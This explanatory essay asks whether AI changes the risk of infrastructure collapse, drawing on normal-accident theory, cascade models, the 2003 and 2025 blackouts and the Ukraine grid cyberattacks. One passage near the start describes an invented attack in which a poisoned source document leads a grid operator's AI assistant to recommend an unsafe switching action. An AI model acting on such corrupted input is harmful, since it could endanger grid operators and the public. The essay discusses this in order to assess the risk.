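# Does AI change the risk of infrastructure collapse, or only extend an existing dependence on complex technology?

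## The question and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure is the systems that a society cannot go without for long: electricity, water, payments, communications, transport, and health care. All of them ran on complex technology well before anyone connected an AI model to them, and they already failed, sometimes across whole regions and after very small initial problems. Peerenboom and Fisher, in *System and Sector Interdependencies*, date national attention to the problem in the United States to 1997, when a presidential commission reported that the country's security and prosperity depended on "increasingly complex and interdependent infrastructures". Both the operators of these systems and the people who attack them now use AI. The question is whether AI changes the risk that infrastructure collapses or only extends an existing dependence on complex technology.

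Much of the equipment runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical things, as opposed to the office IT used for email and billing. OT relies heavily on the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and then opens a valve, runs a pump or throws a switch. A PLC at a waterworks might monitor the level in a tank and start a pump when it drops below a set mark. Anyone who can change that mark remotely can empty the tank. When a PLC fails or operators stop trusting it, they need a manual fallback, which is the ability to run or restore the service by hand. For a valve, that requires a handwheel and someone on shift who knows how far to turn it.

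### Two positions

The fullest case that AI changes the risk comes from researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 226 sources and concluded that frontier AI "reshapes the structure, not only the magnitude" of security risk in critical infrastructure. By frontier AI they mean large general-purpose models, including AI agents, which take actions through software tools over many steps. They argue that AI weakens the assumptions behind older safeguards, which were that systems behave within known bounds, control networks are separate from office networks, and decisions are made at human speed.

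Thapa and colleagues treat only some of these dangers as new. Operators trusted machines too readily long before language models, and attackers could already poison the data from which a system learned. AI makes other old dangers worse, such as the dependence of many operators on one supplier, which now becomes dependence on one model. They count mainly speed and coordination as new, since software can act before people can check or approve the action, and agents can link several stages of an attack that used to need close human direction.

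Their illustration is a plausible but invented case in which a grid operator uses an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of those documents. During a difficult hour, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, a tired employee accepts it, and other tools then reuse the same wrong information. Of the sources in the review, 157 address what AI lets attackers and defenders do, and only 23 address how failures spread from one system to another (a source could count under several headings). Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread sparse. The spread of failures matters most to a collapse, and there the case that AI changes the risk rests more on reasoning about mechanisms than on recorded events.

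Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give a different reason to expect AI to change the risk. A model trained on past data copes with ordinary variation but does worst in a crisis unlike anything in that data, which is when an operator most needs help. Since nearly every other service depends on electricity and communications, a mistake in either can disrupt many other services.

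Analysts on the other side see AI as speeding up known attacks on known weaknesses. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, a news article that followed Anthropic's threat report of August 2025, John Halstead of the Centre for Governance of AI argued from base rates. NotPetya, possibly the costliest cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and other very large attacks usually cost hundreds of millions. Those losses were serious, but none caused a society to collapse. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, added that attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but a flaw stays fixed once a defender has repaired it. He expected the long run to favour defence and called the interim "kind of scary".

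Halstead and Schneier also doubted that a model could break into a well-defended network by itself. They were judging the models of 2025, which Schneier expected to improve, so that doubt should carry little weight now. The base-rate argument has held up better because it doesn't depend on any particular model. Thapa and colleagues even give it some support, finding that attackers who use AI still need access to the target, knowledge of its industrial protocols and some understanding of the physical process.

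Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told Transformer in reply that nobody has used language models in this way before, so there is no database from which to estimate a rate. Past damage is a good guide to future damage if roughly the same process produces both, and the two camps disagree mainly about whether it does.

### Outages and collapse

People use "collapse" for anything from a few hours of disruption at an airport to the end of civilisation. Here, infrastructure collapse means the loss of essential services over a large region for longer than stocks, backups and substitutes last. An outage is any shorter or smaller loss. A one-evening blackout in ten million homes is an outage, and so is a month without tap water in one small town, because tankers can bring water from the next town.

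The threshold depends on what people have in reserve. A hospital with three days of diesel can ride out a two-day blackout, but without a delivery it will have no backup power on the fourth day of a longer one, even though nothing new has broken. Fuel deliveries may also depend on the power supply, which would make the reserve smaller than it looks on paper.

A rough measure of an outage's size is service-hours lost, which is the number of people or customers without a service multiplied by the hours they are without it. Ten million people without power for five hours lose 50 million service-hours, and so do one million people without power for fifty hours, but the second event is far closer to a collapse. Service-hours are useful for comparing outages, but duration needs to be tracked separately because the combined figure is a poor way to detect the threshold.

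A society can still recover from collapse in this sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) studies a far worse outcome, the permanent loss of the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, and warns that severe disruption alone does not establish it. Similarly, evidence that AI can cause an outage is not enough to show that it can cause a collapse.

### Normal accidents and the organisations that avoid them

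The best-known theory of why complex technology fails comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accidents* starts from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies all fail now and then. Engineers add alarms and spares to cope with these failures. Trouble comes when two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered.

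A failure is likely to end badly in a system with two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another has this property, while an assembly line mostly does not. Tight coupling means that there is little slack, or little time to step in, before one failure causes the next. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book on the patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, defines a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started.

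A system can have one property without the other. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so a department can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. A dam is simple but tightly coupled, so people can understand its failure and still be unable to stop it. Perrow worries about systems with both properties, and his chart puts power grids at the tightly coupled end. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. Such accidents are "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

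Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three of them had failed before, and the staff could easily have handled any one alone. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident worked out enough of what was happening to save the rest.

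The fourth failure was in a newly installed safety device. In the theory, safety devices can add risk because they are also parts. They can break, send false signals or interact with nearby parts, and managers who trust them may run the plant harder. The later edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds the case of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Thapa and colleagues describe a possible AI version, in which automatic protection systems installed near one another could react to each other's actions and amplify a disturbance they were meant to damp. They propose this mechanism without citing a recorded case on a working grid.

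Perrow also argued that it is hard to organise control of a system that is both tightly coupled and interactively complex. Tight coupling requires central command, because events move fast and only those at the top can see the whole system. But only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so interactive complexity requires local judgement. An automatic controller is fast enough for a tightly coupled system, but if Sharma and Pursiainen are right about unprecedented situations, it is badly suited to making sense of odd combinations of faults.

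Perrow's theory covers fewer accidents than is often assumed, which matters for any claim about AI. He holds that most accidents are ordinary, preventable component failures. He attributes the chemical leak at Bhopal, India, and the Chernobyl nuclear accident to large, avoidable mistakes, with complexity at most a contributing factor. He also concedes that catastrophes are hard to produce. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but the other conditions for a catastrophe (the wind, people nearby, and a lack of warning) were never all present.

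High-reliability research developed as a reply, on the premise that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with remarkably few serious failures, and that it is worth finding out how. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who wrote *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), studied air traffic control, a Californian utility's grid management, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers looked the least promising, because nearly the whole crew turns over every forty months or so and many sailors are about twenty years old. Rochlin and colleagues credit the carriers' good record to constant training, in which almost everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another, and to rules that let the most junior person on deck halt flight operations without being punished for a mistaken call. When the Navy cut one ship's training period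 by only two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably no single person in the Navy was familiar with all the tasks involved in flying aircraft from a carrier, yet the ships worked. So the fact that nobody understands the whole of a power grid or a payment network, which was also true before AI, isn't enough to show that these systems have outgrown the people who run them. Keeping them running seems to depend on whether enough people know each part, practise it regularly and can reach one another in time. AI could weaken this arrangement by taking over the practice, or strengthen it by improving the training.

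The reply also has weaknesses. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and, as Perrow reports, found that normal-accident theory explained them better. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, the original research covered units inside larger organisations that were not necessarily representative. A carrier's flight deck also has a budget and a discipline that a small water utility cannot match. Still, the two schools disagree less than their slogans suggest. Perrow says that accidents in such systems are inevitable and rare, and his opponents say that hard work makes them rarer. For AI, the first school draws attention to the new connections that a model brings into a control room, and the second to how staff use the model after installation.

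### Cascades and common-mode failures

A cascade is a failure that spreads because each failed part overloads or disables others, as in the 2003 North American blackout. Suppose a substation has two transformers, each running at 60 per cent of its capacity. If one fails, the other has to carry 120 per cent, so its protection switches it off. The load then moves to the next substation, making it more likely to fail. The defining feature, according to Dobson in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, is that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

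In a common-mode failure, many systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw, without one failure causing the next. For example, forty unconnected pumping stations in forty towns would all stop at midnight if their controllers ran the same software with the same date error. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 was a common-mode failure.

These failures need different remedies. Spare capacity and separation stop a cascade. If two transformers each run at 45 per cent of capacity, one can carry the whole load when the other fails. The pumping stations need different kinds of controller or a manual fallback, because they were already separate and a spare controller of the same make would not help.

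Real events often combine cascading failures with failures from a shared cause. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the winter storm that struck Texas in February 2021 set off a failure in natural gas production, which spread to gas-fired power stations, then to the wider grid, to water distribution and to the petrochemical industry. No single operator was responsible, and the cascade did not need AI. The storm was also a shared cause, because cold weather can freeze one plant whether or not another has failed.

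AI could plausibly contribute to either process. A model that controls equipment adds a link through which failures can spread, and a model that hundreds of operators rent from the same company is a shared component. The second is easier to believe on present evidence, because it only requires suppliers to sell the same product to many customers, as they have always done.

### Three numbers and a new route

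"Risk" bundles together three quantities: how often failures start, how far they spread and how long repair takes. With averages for each, a first estimate of the yearly loss is

service-hours lost per year = failures per year × people affected per failure × hours until repair.

Ten failures a year, each affecting 50,000 people for four hours, add up to two million lost service-hours a year. Doubling the number of failures, the number of people affected, or the length of each failure doubles the total.

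The estimate is too low when larger failures also last longer, as they tend to because repair crews and spare parts run short. Suppose nine of the ten failures affect 10,000 people for two hours each, and the tenth affects 410,000 people for 22 hours. The averages are still 50,000 people and four hours, but the total loss is 9.2 million service-hours, and the large failure accounts for about 98 per cent of it. An AI tool that doubled the number of small failures would raise this total by about 2 per cent. A tool that delayed repair of the large failure by a day would roughly double the total, and the region's reserves could run out before service returned.

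"AI changes the risk" can therefore mean that AI raises any of the three numbers. It can also mean, more strongly, that AI opens a route to failure that could not exist without it. Neither claim implies the other, since a new route may be so rare that it hardly affects the total, and an old route can become far more dangerous if AI makes it easy to exploit. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that the initiating failure, its spread and the loss of recovery each need their own evidence, because evidence for one step does not support the others. The two camps often address different steps. Schneier's argument about finding and fixing flaws concerns how often attacks succeed in starting a failure, while the most distinctive claims of Thapa and colleagues concern spread and the loss of human control.

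AI may also push each number down. Schneier imagines tools that find flaws before a product ships, so fewer failures would start. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing load on a grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow to stop a cascade. For repair, Thapa and colleagues list sorting alarms, summarising incidents and investigating anomalies as uses of AI. They add that utilities are at a disadvantage, because an attacker can try whatever works while a utility has to show that its tool is safe before relying on it. Nobody knows how long that disadvantage will last, and the answer may differ a great deal between a national grid company and a rural water board.

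### The counterfactual comparison

The test of whether AI mattered in an incident is a counterfactual comparison between what happened and how the same event would have gone at the same date if AI had not been involved. A mention of AI in the incident report does not settle the question.

Suppose an attacker uses a chatbot to write a script that changes the settings of a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a water utility, and the PLC is on the open internet with its factory password. If, without the chatbot, the attacker would have found a ready-made script on a forum the same afternoon, AI only saved a little work. If the attacker would have needed three weeks and reached one utility instead of forty, AI raised the number of failures that start, although each began with an old weakness. AI created a new route only if nobody could have carried out the attack by other means.

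The comparison with and without AI has to use the same date, because other things change along with AI, as utilities connect more equipment to the internet and experienced staff retire. Comparing 2026 with 2010 would attribute the effects of all these changes to AI. An earlier case of the same type is still useful as evidence of what people could already do without AI. If attackers once achieved the same result by hand, the claim that AI created a new route is doubtful, though the claim that it made such attacks cheaper or more common could still be true.

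No one can observe the event that did not happen, so the answer is always a judgement, and some judgements will be shaky. The events that get attention are also a biased sample. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, and never visit the plants that had both and ran without trouble. Control rooms likewise produce no incident report when a model catches a fault early or when an operator ignores a model's bad advice. A list of AI incidents can establish that a route to failure exists, but estimating the rate of failure also requires counting the uneventful days.

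## The 2003 North American blackout: a cascade without AI

The blackout of 14 August 2003 is a good baseline for claims about AI and power grids because it was very large and happened without AI. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), it affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States did not get power back for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

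If all 50 million people had been without power for four days, the loss would have been 4.8 billion service-hours. The real figure is probably far lower, since only some places were without power that long. Most of the region had an outage rather than a collapse, although backup fuel may have run out in the places that waited longest.

### An ordinary afternoon in Ohio

The trouble began at FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines fed Cleveland and Akron. The day was hot, but operators had coped with higher demand earlier that summer. Grid operators follow a rule that the system must be able to lose any single line or generator without the failure spreading. After such a loss, they have 30 minutes to restore that margin. The Task Force calculated that at 15:05 the system still met the rule and could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures. About an hour later, no one could have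 prevented its collapse.

At 13:31 a 597 MW generator at Eastlake, on the shore of Lake Erie, tripped, or shut down automatically. Two other large units that normally held up the voltage around Cleveland were already off, so the grid had less margin than it appeared to. The lines into the city had to carry more imported power, but they were still within their ratings.

Meanwhile the Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability for FirstEnergy and dozens of other grid areas, had lost its main monitoring tool, the state estimator. A state estimator fits measurements from part of a network to a mathematical model and works out the voltages and flows everywhere else. A second program then uses the result to test what would happen if each line or generator failed. At about 12:15 MISO's estimator produced a bad result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst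 switched off the estimator's automatic runs, which took place every five minutes, while he corrected the problem. He forgot to switch them back on before he went to lunch.

Staff noticed the problem at about 14:40. By then a line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and gone out of service. The model had again not been updated to show the outage, and the estimator failed a second time. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was still working. The estimator did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

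### Why the operators did not know they were blind

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14. The software scanned incoming readings and used sounds and screen signals to flag anything important, such as a line going dead. It was part of a control system that had entered service in 1995 and had its last major update in 1998. The company had already decided to replace that system.

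FirstEnergy's analysis suggests that the alarm program stalled while handling one event. It produced no further alarms, and new readings piled up until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. At 14:41 the server running the program failed. The system then moved everything to a backup server, as designed, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

Each server failure triggered an automatic page to the IT staff, who restarted the main server at 15:08. The diagnostics showed every process running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, which was still receiving no alarms.

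The operators had clues that their computers were failing. At 14:19 one of them discussed three failed dial-up links with a caller, at 14:32 scheduling staff mentioned totals that had not updated, and at times a screen took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Yet the Task Force found that for over an hour nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly. The control system was still collecting valid data and could still operate equipment, and the silence of the alarms could easily be mistaken for a sign that nothing was wrong. FirstEnergy's alarm system had no function to warn of its own failure. If the operators had known about it, they could have looked for trouble by checking the screens one by one, though this would have been slow. The control room also lacked the large wall map of lines and plants that many others had. Its paper chart recorders kept scrolling,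 but most of the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

FirstEnergy's operators did not believe accurate reports they received by phone. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called about a line the two companies shared, which had tripped and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it, so it let the matter drop. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own equipment and got the same response. A minute later, AEP dismissed its reading as a fluke, although the reading was correct.

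More calls came from power stations and from another FirstEnergy control centre. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating. The operators and IT staff discussed shutting down and restarting the whole control system, which later proved to be the only fix. The operators reasonably refused, because the grid already looked precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information for an unknown length of time.

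FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training for emergencies and had never been through a major disturbance. Some worked across the hall from one another, and they kept separate handwritten logs. Rochlin and colleagues credited constant drill for the safety of aircraft carriers. FirstEnergy's arrangements were nearly the opposite, and they would have been a weakness with any software.

### Trees and relays

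Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and failed within 36 minutes. The first failed at 15:05 while carrying 44 per cent of its rated load, the second at 15:32 at 88 per cent, and the third at 15:41 at 93 per cent of its emergency rating. A tree-trimming crew working nearby saw the second line make contact. Lines sag as they heat up, and the loss of the first line made the second sag further. But the Task Force blamed overgrown trees rather than overloading, the usual explanation, because all three lines were operating within their limits when they touched the trees.

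The power these lines had carried moved to the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which did overload. One of them carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes before it tripped. Sammis-Star, the last 345-kilovolt route into northern Ohio from the south-east, tripped two seconds later, at 16:05:57.

Sammis-Star had not touched anything. A protective relay disconnected it after measuring the ratio of voltage to current,

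apparent impedance = voltage ÷ current.

A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio of voltage to current falls. A severe overload has the same effect, and this relay could not distinguish the two. It followed its settings when it disconnected a line that had no fault.

The Task Force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that moment would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the demand eventually lost. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this, and nobody did it by hand.

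For the next three minutes the grid settled after each loss. Then two more major lines in Ohio failed within eight seconds of each other, and at 16:10:36 the lines across Michigan began to fail. Two and a half seconds later Cleveland lost its last link to Pennsylvania. Power bound for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit now had to travel the long way around Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from a few hundred megawatts to 3,700, and generators across the region disconnected to avoid damage. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were off.

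Besides Sammis-Star, thirteen important lines tripped because their relays reacted to overloads in the same way, so the cascade included a common-mode failure. The Task Force judged that without those relay settings, the lines might have stayed in service for 15 minutes to an hour, perhaps long enough for someone to understand the problem and cut demand.

### The branching model

Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and colleagues have used a simple piece of mathematics, the branching process, to describe how cascades grow. Demographers first used it to study how family names die out. One component fails and causes, on average, k further failures. Each of those causes k more on average, so the second generation contains k² failures and the third k³. If k is below 1, the expected total is

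1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

The expected total, counting the first failure, is 5 failures when k = 0.8, 10 when k = 0.9, 20 when k = 0.95, and 100 when k = 0.99. A small change in k matters more the closer k is to 1. Raising k by 0.01 adds about a quarter of a failure to the total at 0.8, but more than one failure at 0.9. At k = 1 and above, the expected total is infinite.

Cascade sizes are also very uneven. If the number of failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the standard choice for counts of independent rare events) and k is 0.9, about 41 per cent of cascades end with the first failure. A few grow very large, which raises the average to 10 failures and the standard deviation to 30. A grid near the threshold can therefore seem reliable for years.

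The model allows a comparison of two ways AI might affect a grid. Suppose ten failures start each year and k is 0.8, for a total of 50 failures. If an AI tool helped attackers double the number that start to 20, the total would rise to 100. Raising k to 0.9 instead, for instance by linking equipment that used to operate separately, would have the same effect. The model is therefore a reason to worry at least as much about new connections as about the number of attacks, which gets most of the attention in arguments about AI and infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues found little evidence on how failures spread, though, so any figure for AI's effect on k would be a guess.

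Real grids don't meet all of the model's assumptions, and the 2003 blackout violated several. The simplest version keeps k constant, but in 2003 three major lines failed in 36 minutes and then thousands of events followed in less than three minutes. The model also assumes that an earlier failure causes each new one, but the trees near the lines had been growing for years. The third line to fail had already touched its tree at 14:27, before either of the other two failed. Counting its loss purely as an effect of theirs would make the estimate of k too high.

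An average k also ignores location. Losing the southern Ohio line that disrupted MISO's estimator had almost no electrical effect on FirstEnergy's system, whereas losing Sammis-Star led to the blackout of much of the north-east. Real cascades also have to end, and this one stopped partly because denser, higher-voltage networks to the south and west absorbed the swings, and partly because the grid broke into electrical islands. Most of New England kept its power because its island had enough generation to meet demand.

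For these reasons, the model is better suited to a long record of disturbances than to a single blackout. With a long record, it can help estimate how often small failures grow into large ones. The model also treats k as a fixed property of the grid, although operators can lower k by cutting demand in time.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of continental Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind on its page *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Digital Substation, a trade site, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, together about half the demand lost in 2003. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, while parts of the United States waited four days in 2003.

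The cause was excessive voltage, whereas Ohio's voltage had been too low. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, a back-and-forth exchange of energy between equipment and the network that does no useful work. Voltage falls when equipment absorbs more reactive power and rises when it absorbs less. Lightly loaded lines also raise voltage.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the blackout to several conditions that built up during the morning. Power flows began to oscillate, and the French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations with agreed measures that also reduced the load on the lines. This raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Many renewable plants could not respond to the rise because they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. Some conventional generators absorbed less reactive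 power than the rules required and faced no financial penalty for it.

Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during earlier spells of low voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

At 12:32:57 a transformer tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation near Granada. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Another 727 MW disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 MW a second after that. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco. Automatic protection cut off customers, which might have prevented the blackout in Ohio. It could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage, because cutting demand reduces the load on the lines, which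 raises the voltage.

ENTSO-E's root-cause tree for the Iberian blackout lists voltage limits, protection settings, generator behaviour and manual switching, but not AI. Someone in the Spanish electricity market may well have used a machine-learning forecast that day, but the blackout can be explained without one. Solar and wind power do not explain it by themselves either. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) quotes ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, as saying that the problem was voltage control, not renewables.

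Europe's grid failed in a new way in 2025 because its generators had changed and its rules had not kept up, so a new kind of failure is not necessarily a sign of AI. If a grid that uses AI has an unfamiliar kind of blackout, investigators will need to make the same careful comparison before blaming AI.

### What AI could have improved

In Ohio the most useful improvement would have been a timer that sounded a warning when the alarm program stopped producing output. Such timers are old technology, and AI would add little to them. Better demand forecasting would not have changed much either. One FirstEnergy operator complained that demand was well above what he had expected, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the grid was secure at 15:05 with demand at that level.

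A stronger case for AI is that it could have connected the scattered clues. From 14:32 onwards, FirstEnergy received accurate reports from neighbours, power stations and its own staff, but no one put them together until about 15:45. An assistant that followed the calls, logs and server pages could have pointed out that a neighbour was reporting trips for which FirstEnergy had no alarms. Even a modest hint would have been valuable with more than 90 minutes left before Sammis-Star tripped. AI might also have helped with tree trimming. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but people in an aircraft are bad at judging the gap between branch and wire. Software that measured the gap from aerial scans could have shown crews where to cut first.

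FirstEnergy already had a program for testing the effect of further failures. It was probably running that afternoon, but nobody consulted it. AEP saw the danger to the third line and asked for power trades across the region to be reduced. Later analysis showed that this would hardly have helped, because most of the line's load served local customers. A better tool might have recommended cutting off customers in Cleveland instead, but someone at FirstEnergy would still have had to trust the recommendation and give the order, and MISO lacked clear authority to step in.

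An AI monitor could also have repeated the original fault. If it took its data from FirstEnergy's failing servers, it might have stopped working when they did, or shown operators normal conditions based on old readings. Staff who had learned to rely on it would have had one more reason to dismiss the phone calls.

In Spain, monitoring could have helped only before 12:32:57, because after that the operators had less than half a minute. The first significant voltage swings began at about 10:30, which left about two hours to act. A good forecast of voltage might have persuaded staff to reconnect the reactors earlier. Software could also have checked generators' protection settings against the rules, and ENTSO-E found that many did not comply. Automatic voltage control is the remedy for the final seconds, and the panel describes its recommended solutions as already technically feasible.

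Sharma and Pursiainen's warning about unprecedented events applies here too. A model trained only on Europe's past blackouts would have had no example of one caused by rising voltage. A simulation based on the physics of the grid needs no earlier example, but it requires accurate information about how each generator will behave, and on 28 April some generators did not behave as the rules required.

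## The attacks on Ukraine's grid and the estimate for a week-long US blackout

So far, deliberate blackouts have been far milder than accidental ones such as the Ohio and Iberian grid failures. Hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016, without AI, and both times crews restored power within hours. A deliberate blackout could in principle be far worse than an accidental one, because an attacker can choose the time and the targets.

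### December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power at three Ukrainian companies that distribute electricity to homes and businesses. The attacks began within 30 minutes of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were off for three hours. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre, and SANS, a security training institute, calls these the first publicly acknowledged cyberattacks to cause power outages.

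The attackers prepared for a long time, entering through office computers, stealing staff credentials and learning how each company ran its equipment. Security was weak enough for them to have stayed inside for six months or more. Their malware helped them get in and slowed the recovery, but the attackers themselves cut the power, remotely using the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers. They also wiped computers and disabled communications equipment so that dispatchers could not simply reconnect everything. At one company they tied up the call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting the outage.

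E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and their ability to carry out a synchronised, multistage attack at many sites, rather than their tools or technical expertise. They still rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage reached a small share of the country's consumers and ended quickly, though the three companies probably saw it as critical.

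Accounts differ on how long the outage lasted. Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) gives six hours for about 80,000 customers of one company, Prykarpattyaoblenergo. Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) counts roughly 53 affected substations across the three companies and says power was back in under four hours. Crews restored power by going to the substations and switching the equipment by hand. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, records that the companies then had to run their networks under constraints for some time.

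### December 2016

The second attack hit a single substation on the high-voltage transmission network and cut off 200 MW of demand for an hour and a quarter. According to Idaho National Laboratory, it cut off more demand than the 2015 attack but affected fewer customers. The lost demand was about a third of one per cent of that lost in the 2003 blackout. Staff again restored supply by switching to manual operation.

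This time software did much of what human operators had done a year earlier. The malware could map the equipment on a control network and send it commands automatically. It contained no AI and followed instructions its makers had written in advance. Idaho National Laboratory considered this design more dangerous because it could shorten the time an attacker needs to get into position, and attackers could adapt it for other utilities using the same communications standards. Automated attacks on a grid are therefore about a decade old, so a claim that AI changes the risk has to rest on something more specific, such as software that can deal with equipment its makers did not anticipate.

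The malware was also meant to disable protective relays, which might have exposed lines to damage when crews reconnected them, but mistakes in the code made that step fail. The 2016 outage was therefore small partly because of luck, and better programming, with or without AI, could avoid such mistakes.

### What limited the damage

In both years, crews restored power mainly by operating breakers by hand. The attackers had taken away remote control, but the transformers and lines were intact, and crews who knew how to operate the breakers could reach them. Switching a breaker to manual also prevents an attacker from opening it again remotely.

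The attackers' aims may also have limited the damage. CCDCOE thinks the 2015 group most likely wanted to test remote operations against Ukraine's energy system. If so, the outage is a poor guide to the worst they could have done.

Manual fallback fails when there are too few people to do it. Baltavia, named in the title of the Idaho National Laboratory paper, is an invented country in a training exercise. Its utility has cut costs until it can staff only a few substations at once, and a crew needs an average of three hours or more to reach a site and get ready. Suppose ten crews spend three hours on each substation. They can restore 50 substations in 15 hours, but 500 would take them 150 hours, more than six days. A larger region has more crews, so restoration takes longer only if the number of substations attacked grows faster than the number of crews. A broad enough attack could still cause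 a long outage without breaking any equipment.

### GovAI's $100 billion attack

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Halstead works, has considered a far larger attack. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, about ten times the estimated cost of NotPetya. That would be a collapse rather than an outage, because many hospitals, water utilities and phone networks would run out of backup fuel, and no unaffected area would be close enough to help.

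The figure works out to a loss of about $143 per person per day. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* summarises a separate estimate by the industrial security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group. They put the damage from cutting off 100,000 customers at nearly $39 million a day, or about $390 per customer. A customer is a metered account, usually a household or a business. At 2.5 people per customer, the loss is about $156 per person per day, close to GovAI's figure.

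Other estimates are much higher. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's described a hypothetical attack that would leave 93 million Americans without power. Insurance Journal gives the cost as $243 billion, rising above $1 trillion in the most extreme version. These totals depend heavily on how long the modellers assume the power stays off and how many indirect losses they count, so a dollar figure alone is little help in judging how hard the attack would be to carry out.

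GovAI analyses two ways to cause such a blackout. One is to physically damage critical equipment, so that parts of the grid could not run until someone repaired or replaced it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that a new transformer can take years to arrive. But it is hard to cause this damage through software, because protective devices exist to prevent it. A US government test in 2007 wrecked a generator through its controls, after staff had turned off the protective equipment.

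The other way is to set off a cascade and then stop the grid from recovering. Starting the cascade may be easier than preventing the recovery, since overgrown trees and a failed alarm system led to one in 2003. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, attackers would have to defeat the repair effort day after day, against crews who by then know they are under attack.

The two kinds of blackout would leave utilities with different problems. The National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption* distinguishes events that leave operators unable to see the state of their network from events that leave monitoring intact but use up the spare parts. Ukraine's utilities had only mild trouble seeing the state of their network, and they never ran out of spare parts.

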